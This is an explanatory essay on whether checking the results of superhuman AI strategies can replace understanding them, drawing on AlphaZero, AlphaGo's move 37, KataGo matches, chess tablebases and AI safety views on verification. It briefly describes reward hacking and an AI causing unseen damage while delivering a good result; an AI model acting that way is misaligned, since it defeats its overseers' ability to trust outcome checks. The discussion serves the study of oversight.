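# When checking the results of a superhuman strategy can replace understanding it

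## Why a strategy that works can look senseless to an expert

Computers now find chess moves, mathematical proofs, programs and plans that work but that experts cannot follow. Anyone who wants to use such a strategy (the moves, steps or plan by which a system reaches a result) can try to work out why it succeeds, which may take years. The alternative is outcome verification, which means judging a strategy by checking its results, without understanding why it works.

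Understanding a strategy means being able to explain its success well enough to predict when it would fail. The ability to predict failure matters most, because almost anyone can tell a plausible story about a win after seeing it. Process evidence is evidence about how a system got to its result, such as a log of its actions or its written reasoning, and it falls between checking results and understanding. A log may show that a program opened a certain file without showing why.

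Chess is a good place to begin. People have studied the game for centuries, and nobody disputes that the machines are better at it.

### How a program comes to outplay its makers

A strategy that works can look senseless to an expert partly because a machine can search far more moves than a person can. A chess program, or engine, lists the moves available, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Engines have followed this scheme since the mathematician Claude Shannon set it out in 1950, as Press and Golubev recount in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). Stockfish 18, currently the strongest engine, evaluates millions of positions a second. Human players look ahead in roughly the same way, but even a grandmaster rarely considers more than a hundred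 moves before choosing one. Stronger players search deeper than weaker ones in complicated positions, as Campitelli and Gobet found, but still not nearly as deep as an engine.

A program that searches ahead in a game needs a way to score the positions it reaches. For decades people wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving set values to things like a bishop or a safe king. That worked for chess, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found good enough rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions from records of games or by playing against themselves.

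A system learns from its own play through reinforcement learning. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes this as learning to behave more successfully given reward, a signal to an agent about the quality of its behaviour. Actions that score well become more likely, and nobody has to know in advance which actions those will be.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training adjusted the numbers in the program's neural network, a very large formula, so that its forecast of who would win moved closer to the actual result. Training also moved the network's first guesses at good moves closer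 to the moves chosen by a search that the same network guided. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to train on.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of the Stockfish of the day. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so speed can't explain the result. AlphaZero was better at selecting which lines to examine, and no person had taught it how to select them. Its makers needed to know how to score a finished game, but not how to beat Stockfish.

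### Where the strangeness comes from

Some good moves look bad because their benefits come late. A move's value depends on the continuations it opens and closes off, and Press and Golubev point out that these may become visible only several moves later. A player who stops looking ahead before then sees the move's disadvantages but not its benefits.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with a rook capture on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1, on White's own back row, and starts moving its pieces to the other side. This takes the immediate pressure off Black's king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare, but it is the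 only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Depth is only part of the explanation. The same researchers distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. To look for the last two, they searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. They then turned the remaining patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

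In the first round, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. They then studied its calculations for those puzzles, and found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles built from the same patterns. The study is tiny, and the researchers call it a proof of concept and concede that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. Whatever explains the improvement, it is striking that some of the best players alive, working carefully, missed three moves in four in the first round, although the researchers had picked the positions for being unlike human chess.

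In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero makes a bishop move whose apparent purpose is to provoke Black into advancing a pawn by one square. Some moves later it gives up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn has moved, and would be lost if it were still on its original square. One grandmaster described an idea from this group of puzzles as useful but "not natural". Such ideas seem unnatural because people learn chess through principles, such as counting material and guarding the king, that lead them to reject such a line before calculating it. AlphaZero was not taught any principles. Its training also didn't reward faster wins, since a win at move 150 earned the same +1 as a win at move 30.

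The machine's chess shares some concepts with human chess. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%.

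Language models, the kind of AI that writes text, have so far been bad at explaining an engine's moves. Press and Golubev asked eight models to name a feature that was present after the engine's preferred move and absent after a weaker one. They then tested each feature on similar positions in which a later mistake had thrown the advantage away. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted the examples but was still true after the advantage had gone, so it didn't explain the advantage. The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%, though the scoring is harsh because it takes the lowest of three accuracies. The averages rose to between 17% and 30% when the models first built up and tested a stock of general features. The experiment is close to a direct test of understanding as defined above, because the reader must be able to tell from the explanation when the move's benefit would disappear.

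*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with a chess engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". Experts can narrow this gap in understanding over time. Go players have improved by studying the unconventional moves of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But such gradual learning is little help to someone who must accept or refuse a strategy within days.

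### Predicting the win without the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had long wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever.

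In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The result can show whether that prediction was wrong.

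*Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, makes this more precise with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an onlooker writes down how likely each legal move seems. A second player, RandomBlue, then replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random, using the onlooker's probabilities. The onlooker's forecasts for each turn are the same for both players, yet any sensible onlooker would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

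A surprising move also means opposite things from the two players. Deep Blue chooses a move only when it estimates a better chance of winning from that move than from any alternative, so a move that looks poor to the onlooker is probably better than it looks. When RandomBlue plays a move that looks poor, it is a blunder chosen at random.

This inference is only as good as the prior belief that the player is strong, and people tend to reverse it by treating strangeness as evidence of skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program can be less competent than people and still be unpredictable to them, merely because it searches in places they find hard to follow. The inference therefore needs separate evidence that the player is skilled.

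In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he believes his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. The usual evidence of ability is a track record. A reader commenting on the post gives the example of Kasparov, who has beaten ordinary masters before and so is expected to do it again.

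Confidence in an outcome therefore depends on the system's record and on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. A good record may not hold under conditions different from those in which the system earned it. The system's aim is also usually harder to know than in chess, where the rules define a win and the programmers built the program to seek one. In most other work, people have to pick a reward that stands in for what they want, and a system may score well on it by means they never intended, without achieving what they want. This problem is known as reward hacking.

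Being unable to foresee a strategy's steps is not enough reason to refuse it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observes that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. Except in games so simple that people already know the best play, such as tic-tac-toe, requiring a machine's moves to be predictable means requiring it to play no better than its user.

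### Three claims that one good result seems to prove

A contractor works on a homeowner's leaking roof with tar and metal strips, doing something the homeowner cannot follow. It rains that night, and the ceiling stays dry. The homeowner is inclined to call this a good repair, which means accepting three different claims.

The result claim is that the contractor achieved the stated result, in this case that the roof kept out that night's rain. The homeowner can check this by feeling the plaster and looking in the attic. Even this simple check can go wrong if the shower missed the street or water is collecting above the insulation.

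A roof repair that keeps out one mild shower may still fail in a February gale, when the wind drives rain up under the tiles. The strategy claim is that the strategy would reach the result again, in new conditions or against the best opposition, and the mild shower is weak evidence for it. The homeowner could wait for worse weather, or find someone who understands roofs well enough to say what would make this one fail.

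The conduct claim is that the contractor did and caused nothing unwanted while fixing the roof. He might have blocked the attic vents, so that damp will rot the timbers, or tipped the old tiles over the neighbour's fence. The ceiling would be just as dry, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal either problem. The homeowner needs process evidence, such as photographs from the roof or a conversation with the neighbour.

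Good work can also have a bad result. A sound and honest repair can leak on its first night because a branch falls on it.

Cui and colleagues give an example in which a claim about a result is true but a claim about the strategy is false. In tic-tac-toe, a player moving second follows a fixed order of priorities: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. This earns a draw against an opponent who opens in the centre. But if the opponent opens in a corner and takes the opposite corner after the player takes the centre, the player following the rule takes a third corner. The opponent then has to block by taking the fourth, which also creates two threats to win at once. No number of draws against centre openings would reveal this flaw.

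The hundred games AlphaZero played against Stockfish settle the result claim. They are good evidence that AlphaZero would again hold its own against that version of Stockfish at a minute a move, but weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent who had looked for its weaknesses. The conduct claim barely arises, because a chess player can only make legal moves on the board. A contractor on a roof, or a program with access to a company's files, has far more room to do damage while delivering the promised result.

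## What one win shows about one move: AlphaGo's move 37

Someone who judges a strategy by its results must first say which claim the results should support. People often skip this step, as they did with a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in game 2 looked like a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. People have since cited "move 37" as proof that a machine can have brilliant ideas no human would consider.

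Nobody doubts the result claim that AlphaGo won game 2. But people usually tell the story to support a strategy claim about one move, that move 37 gave AlphaGo a better chance of winning than the ordinary alternatives. A single win is almost no evidence for that claim.

### The stone on the fifth line

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more territory wins. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are common, but AlphaGo, playing Black, used one on the fifth line from the edge, further out than players normally do. The usual objection is that this gives the opponent too much safe territory underneath.

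Michael Redmond, the professional commentating on the English broadcast, put the stone on his display board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. He later said the move had changed his mind about the program, which he had thought merely calculated probabilities. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on a Google DeepMind page.

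In a Google Arts & Culture exhibit, one Go player recalls that AlphaGo put the chance of a human choosing move 37 at one in ten thousand. AlphaGo predicted human moves with its policy network. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* reports that this network studied 30 million moves by skilled players until it could predict a player's next move 57% of the time. The board still had more than 300 empty points before move 37, so the network must have given most of them tiny probabilities too. Strong players hardly ever choose such points, and they are usually right to avoid them. The low probability therefore shows that the move was surprising, and if it is evidence about the move's quality at all, it counts slightly against it.

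AlphaGo played there because its search overruled the forecast. The search tried out continuations over and over, each time following the move with the largest value of

Q + cP/(1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the continuations already tried from that move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. A move with a probability of 30% starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as that of a move with a probability of 0.01%. But as Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the results then count for more. Bailey also found nothing in DeepMind's paper to guarantee that the program evaluates every legal move at least once, so AlphaGo might have missed move 37 altogether.

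Later programs have made the move look less unusual. KataGo, a free program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, learned Go mainly by playing against itself. A recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The earlier figure of one in ten thousand was an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, because AlphaGo's network had learned to imitate people.

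KataGo's analysis also suggests the move mattered less than its fame implies. The program's estimate of who will win hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Black had other moves that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine too. Expert players who have studied the position describe move 37 as very good, though not clearly the best. They also say it rested on a judgement that the resulting shapes would be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, rather than on a trick that a patient player could work out. That may be why the professionals watching could neither confirm nor refute it.

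Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, rates the move more highly. In *From games to biology and beyond*, he calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This is weak evidence, because AlphaGo chose all its later moves with that stone already on the board, so the stone was likely to prove useful. If AlphaGo had played elsewhere, it would have fitted its later moves to a different stone, which might now seem just as well placed. The move was decisive only if the game would have gone differently without it, and game 2 contains no information about that. KataGo's estimates at least compare the alternatives, although KataGo also makes mistakes.

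### Lee's move 78 also came before a win

Lee lost the first three games and therefore the match. AlphaGo was ahead in game 4 as well until Lee, playing White, wedged his 78th move between two black stones. AlphaGo then played badly, and Lee won. Many professionals called move 78 a "divine move". AlphaGo had reportedly put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand, the same as for move 37. Both moves were very unlikely, astonished the experts and came before a win, so they have the same evidence in their favor.

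David Silver, who led DeepMind's researchers, cancelled the next day's activities so that the team could look for bugs (IT Brew, 2025). That June, team member Aja Huang told an audience at a Dutch university that they had since patched the weakness, and that the program would now play correctly after move 78 and keep Black's advantage.

If Huang is right, Black had an adequate reply that AlphaGo failed to find, so Lee's win did not show that the move was sound, meaning that it would work against the best reply. Huang's account may deserve slightly less weight because it comes from the losing side and rests on the program's own judgement, but DeepMind could check it by giving the patched program the same position.

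Move 78 was still an excellent choice for Lee. He was losing, and a quiet move would probably have lost slowly. It made sense to play a move that fails against the right answer, provided that answer was hard to find. But someone who concluded from the win that the move was sound, and tried it against the patched program, would have lost.

### How many games it takes to test a move

One game is weak evidence of whether move 37 was better than an ordinary move. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AlphaGo had a 55% chance of winning game 2 from that position if move 37 was no better than an ordinary move, and a 57% chance if it was better. The win is then 0.57/0.55, or about 1.04, times as likely if move 37 was better. An observer who gave the two possibilities equal odds before the game should raise the probability that move 37 was better from 50% to about 51% after the win, and would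 have lowered it to about 49% after a loss.

The factor is so small because the result also depended on every other move by both players. A proper test would return to the position and play it out many times, using move 37 in half the games and the ordinary move in the other half. With the same players and time limits in both halves, the other influences average out, and any difference in wins must come from the move. One game cannot provide this comparison because it includes only one of the two moves.

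The number of games this test needs follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each side of the comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games, where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of winning. For 55% and 57% that comes to about 9,700 games with move 37 and 9,700 without it. Larger effects are much easier to find. A move that raised the chance of winning from 55% to 65% would need only about 370 games on each side.

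Lee could not have taken part in such a test, because at one game a day it would last 53 years, and he would soon memorize the position. Programs would have to play both sides, with some randomness in their choices, since two programs that always chose the same move in a given position would repeat the same game.

The replays measure the move's value only for the players that take part in them. Suppose move 37 raises the chance of winning by two percentage points when KataGo plays both sides. A person who copies the move may gain less, because they may not know how to follow it up, and because later mistakes in games between people are so large that a small early advantage rarely decides the game. The same problem arises outside Go whenever somebody takes one step from a machine's plan and does the rest without the machine.

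### What the match did verify

The games are much better evidence of AlphaGo's overall strength than of the quality of any one move. Opinion before the match was divided. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave both sides an equal chance. Experts had also found errors in the games AlphaGo had won against Fan Hui, the European champion, five months earlier.

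A sceptic might have expected AlphaGo to win one game in ten against Lee, and an enthusiast four in five. AlphaGo's first win favours the enthusiast's estimate by a factor of 8, and the full result of four wins and a loss favours it by a factor of about 900. A single game can be strong evidence of how well AlphaGo plays because the two predictions were so different, even though the same game barely changes the odds that a particular move was good.

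Five games were too few to show precisely how strong AlphaGo was. The enthusiast's advantage over someone who expected an even match, as Hajin Lee did, is only a factor of 2.6, and an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time. The match showed that AlphaGo was among the best players in the world, and later results showed how far ahead programs were getting. An improved version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

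The program's strength is also the best reason for an outsider to think move 37 was good. A strong player chose it, so it was probably better than it looked, and the same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's odd moves. But this reasoning works on average, over many moves, and can fail for any particular one. For example, AlphaGo also chose the replies to move 78 that lost it the game.

### A human win in 2026

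In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, so Shin received a handicap and extra time meant to make the chances roughly equal. The title of PC Gamer's article, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, could easily mislead readers into thinking that people had caught up with the machines.

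Shin played Black and began each game with two stones already on the board. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). A two-stone handicap can change who wins. Lee Sedol beat another program, HanDol, with that handicap and lost to it the next day without one (The Korea Times, 2021).

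The handicap also shows how much an estimate of winning chances depends on who is playing. Two stones are worth about 18 points, and now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's chance of winning at the start of game 3 at 99%. Such figures normally come from an engine and assume that an engine plays both sides. People do much worse with the same head start. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, says that professionals often play casual two-stone games online against FineArt, another strong program, and lose about 90% of them.

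Like AlphaGo's move 37, KataGo's first stone in game 1 was a surprise. It approached a corner from so far away that Morse calls it astoundingly unlikely under the settings he believes the organisers used. KataGo has a handicap mode, which it learned by playing with more search against copies of itself with less. In this mode it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly. The organisers had turned such features down, but Shin took the strange move as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him. According to Morse's account of a later interview, Shin then defended too much, overcorrected by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

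A baffling move again came before a win, and this time it may have worked by upsetting the opponent. Thousands of replays between two programs would not show that effect, because programs don't get upset. The Chinese report similarly describes how, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume it has already calculated the consequences. This affects how they play even when the assumption is wrong.

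In the other two games, Shin adapted his play to his opponent. He opened game 2 with a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised with the help of KataGo's own analysis. It filled part of the board and left the program less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure later but won by 4.5 points. In game 3 he avoided fighting and won by 11.5 points, losing about seven points of his starting lead over the whole game. Morse thinks Shin gave up many of those points on purpose, in exchange for simpler positions. Shin used none of the known attacks that beat strong Go programs.

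An engine marks each of those concessions as a small mistake, which it would be for an engine. But for a person who is ahead and facing an opponent who judges the board better, giving up half a point to remove a complication can be the right move. KataGo's evaluation of move 37 is limited in the same way, because it measures how good the move is for a player like KataGo.

Shin's win also establishes little. If his chance in each game had been the 10% that professionals manage against FineArt, he would have won at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. His chances were probably better than that, but three games are too few to show why. He is the strongest player alive, he had hours to think while the online games allow a minute a move, and KataGo was not at its most aggressive, which Morse suspects explains the size of the last win. The sponsors hope to hold the match every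 year, and Morse says that next time they may keep the two stones but switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns. If Shin loses that match, the score alone won't show which of the two changes made the difference.

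## Find out whether a complete check exists: chess endgames and short certificates

Five games can show that a program is strong, and thousands of replays can estimate what one move is worth, but neither rules out an opponent with a better reply. A complete check would, because it covers every case the claim is about. Few strategies have such a check, but it is the first thing to look for, because a strategy that passes needs no further evidence in its favour.

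### Solving an endgame backwards

An endgame tablebase is a complete check for chess positions with few pieces. It lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, and shows who wins with perfect play and how long the win takes. The mathematician Richard Bellman published the method in 1965, as Stiller recounts in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996).

The program that builds the table starts from the end of the game. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks every checkmate as a loss in 0 for the player whose turn it is. It then works backwards, marking a position as a win in 1 if the player to move can leave the opponent with a loss in 0, and as a loss in 2 if every move gives the opponent a win in 1. The program repeats these steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and every position still without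 a label is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for smaller endgames first.

Stiller did this for six-piece endgames, most of which have about 6 billion positions. His computer had 65,536 processors and took two or three minutes for each step backwards.

Anyone can check an entry in the finished table by looking only at the positions one move away. Each label describes the prospects of the player to move, and each player's move counts separately:

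- A position is a win in n if some move reaches a loss in n − 1 and no move reaches a quicker loss.
- A position is a loss in n if every move reaches a win for the opponent and the longest of those wins takes n − 1.
- A position is a draw if no move reaches a loss and at least one move reaches another draw, or if the rules end the game there as a draw.

In one game small enough to show in full, two players take turns removing one, three or four coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins.

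| Coins in the pile | Coins the player can leave | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | loss in 0 |
| 1 | 0 | win in 1 |
| 2 | 1 | loss in 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 0 | win in 1 |
| 4 | 3, 1 or 0 | win in 1 |
| 5 | 4, 2 or 1 | win in 3 |
| 6 | 5, 3 or 2 | win in 3 |
| 7 | 6, 4 or 3 | loss in 4 |

Checking the label for seven coins requires looking at only three other rows. Leaving 6, 4 or 3 coins gives the opponent a win in 3, 1 or 1, respectively. The player therefore loses whatever happens, but can hold out longest by leaving 6, so the position is a loss in 4. If every row passes this test, the whole table is right, because each win or loss depends only on labels with smaller numbers, and the wrong label with the smallest number would fail the test.

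The numbers are essential. Suppose the players, Ann and Ben, may also pass. With two coins left, whoever takes one lets the other take the last, so both keep passing and the game is a draw. But a table without numbers could list this position as won for Ann on her turn, because she can pass and leave Ben in a position listed as lost. Ben's position would be listed as lost because taking a coin loses, and passing returns Ann to her "won" position. Each label justifies the other, although nobody ever wins. Numbers expose the error, because Ann's win would have to be both longer and shorter than Ben's loss.

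*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a computer-checked proof that the backward method labels every position correctly. The proof applies to any two-player game that has finitely many positions and meets a few simple conditions. The project's example is a Roman board game in which three hunters try to trap a bear.

### Wins that nobody can follow

The longest win Stiller found was in the endgame of rook and knight against two knights. From the worst starting position, White needs 243 moves to capture a piece safely, counting a move by White and Black's reply as one. Stiller calls the analysis of such positions "fairly impenetrable". In rook and bishop against two knights, White may need 223 moves. The table showed that White generally wins this endgame, which John Roycroft, a leading expert, had described in 1972 as a known draw. Tables by the computer scientist Ken Thompson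 also revealed a win in 71 moves for queen against two bishops, which authorities had judged a general draw since 1634.

In *Endgame tablebases*, Albert Silver (2018) retells a story he heard from the chess journalist Frederic Friedel. Friedel showed Garry Kasparov's training team two positions from the rook-and-bishop endgame. To get from one to the other, White had to find 28 moves in a row, each the only one that kept the win. Friedel asked the team which position came first, and they couldn't tell. "They look completely equivalent," said Kasparov. This second-hand anecdote covers only one pair of positions, but it suggests that the best human players could not recognise progress in this endgame, let alone tell which moves would give up the win.

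With seven pieces, the longest known forced mate takes 549 moves. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky worked through the eight-piece endgames without pawns and found that the longest win took 584. He prefers to count moves to the next capture or promotion rather than to mate, so the two records are not strictly comparable. Some people had expected the eight-piece record to exceed 1,000, according to ChessBase (2022).

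It is still reasonable to accept these wins. A grandmaster who can't explain any of White's 243 moves can understand the rule for checking a label, and a computer can apply that rule to every position. The printed list of 243 moves would be poor evidence on its own because it includes only one of Black's possible replies at each turn. The table covers every reply, so it establishes the strongest form of the strategy claim, that White wins against the best opposition. AlphaZero's hundred games showed only that it could beat one particular opponent.

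The remaining risk is a mistake in the computing. *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, lists many that have happened. One program failed to record certain checkmates, and the error spread to 7 four-piece tables and 35 five-piece ones. Another counted some wins as one move too long because it was built on the assumption that the winning side always makes the capture that ends a phase of play. When the team that solved checkers compared its tables with an independent set, it found errors in both. A program can also misread a correct table, which is how the checkers program KingsRow lost a drawn game in a world championship.

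The best protection is to have someone else compute the table again with different code. Eugene Nalimov, whose tables became the standard, ran a separate check on each one, but that check shared 80% of its code with the program that built the table, so a mistake in the shared code could have gone undetected. Agreement between independent tables is better evidence, provided the comparison can detect the errors that matter. Nalimov's tables and another programmer's contained exactly the same number of positions in which having to move is a disadvantage, even though the other programmer's tables sometimes listed wins as a move too long. Comparing those counts could not reveal this error. For endgames with four pieces and no pawns, Hurd wrote the rules of chess as about 60 formal definitions and used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, to show that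 the tables follow from them.

A table's results also hold only under the rules its makers assumed. Under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Black could draw despite Stiller's 243-move win. Newer tables mark such wins separately. Most tables also leave out castling, which rarely matters so late in a game.

### Strong engines against perfect play

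Researchers can use tablebases to measure how far the best programs are from perfect. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, took nine small endgames and tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design, on every position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, not if it merely delayed a win.

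With a small search of 400 simulated continuations per move, the program made no mistakes with three pieces on the board. With four pieces it made 714 in 20.6 million positions, or one in about 29,000. More than half of these, 423, came in the endgame with one pawn on each side, where the same network made 20,884 mistakes without search. In one position the program needed about 12,000 simulations before it preferred a winning king move to one that only drew. A test on a thousand random four-piece positions would have had a 97% chance of finding no mistakes.

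In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested the engines' neural networks without search, on positions with three to five pieces. In winning positions, Stockfish's network chose a wrong move 1.47% of the time and Leela's 1.32%. These figures don't measure the engines at full strength, and even a small search removed most of the mistakes in the endgames where the researchers tried it. Oddly, when White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of the mistakes by Stockfish's network came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, which most human players would have taken.

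Programs for other games also fall short of perfection. An exact solver exists for certain Go puzzles in which the remaining fights don't affect one another. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) had KataGo play against this solver from winning positions. With a fairly small search, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of one set of games. In one puzzle it never found the only winning move, even with a deep search. They also report an earlier result from the board game Awari, where a complete table showed that the two top programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, though players had assumed they were almost perfect.

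The puzzles are artificial, and nearly all the chess positions are simpler than a typical tournament game. But these are the cases where the correct answers are known, and they show that a program can outplay every human and still make mistakes that no human opponent would expose. A good record against people therefore cannot replace checking against a table when one exists.

### When a complete check is short

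Checking a tablebase means going through billions of entries, but some other claims can be checked completely in a moment. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. The two primes are a certificate, which is extra information delivered with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. Multiplying them shows whether they are the factors, no matter how they were found.

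Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question NP if every true "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube, instead of doubling with every extra digit. The definition doesn't require a certificate for "no". A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle has none.

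AI systems have found new certificates of this kind. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the 4-by-4 case to 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes programs and scores them automatically, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

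Nobody needs to know how AlphaEvolve arrived at the scheme, because anyone can expand it with school algebra. Strassen's smaller scheme shows how. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of their product should be af + bh. Strassen gets it by adding two of his seven products:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

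The unwanted terms cancel. In the 4-by-4 case, a number from one matrix can be multiplied by a number from the other in 256 ways, and each of these products could appear in any of the answer's 16 entries. The check therefore compares 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. A laptop can do this in well under a second. Because the letters stand for any numbers, the check covers every pair of matrices.

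The expansion proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few. AlphaEvolve's packing results have the same limit. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A list of their positions proves that they fit into a hexagon of a given size, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

A winning strategy in a large game generally has no known short certificate, because it must include an answer to every reply. If the opponent has 30 legal moves at each turn, a plan ten moves long must cover 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. A tablebase saves work by entering each position only once, however many lines lead to it. But each extra piece makes the tables more than 100 times as large. The complete seven-piece set takes up more than 18 terabytes, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. Some researchers have suggested that two AIs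 could argue over such a tree of moves, so that a person has to judge only one branch. AlphaGo's move 37 has neither a table nor a certificate, so people are still estimating how good it was.

### Is checking usually easier than finding?

AI safety researchers disagree about how often results will be easy to check. Some hope to give AI systems difficult work, including research on making those systems safe, and then check the results.

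In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who was then working on this problem at OpenAI, argues that judging is easier than producing in most areas of life. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Two committees that judged the same papers still made the same decision 77% of the time.

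That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. The committees could also agree because both missed the same error.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also uses chess as an example, saying "you don't have to understand the strategy to figure out who won". He is right about the result, but knowing who won doesn't settle whether the winner's moves were sound, as Lee Sedol's move 78 in Go against AlphaGo shows.

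Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, takes a similar view to Leike's. He thinks it is much easier to verify that quantum mechanics explains the known experiments than to invent quantum mechanics, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one.

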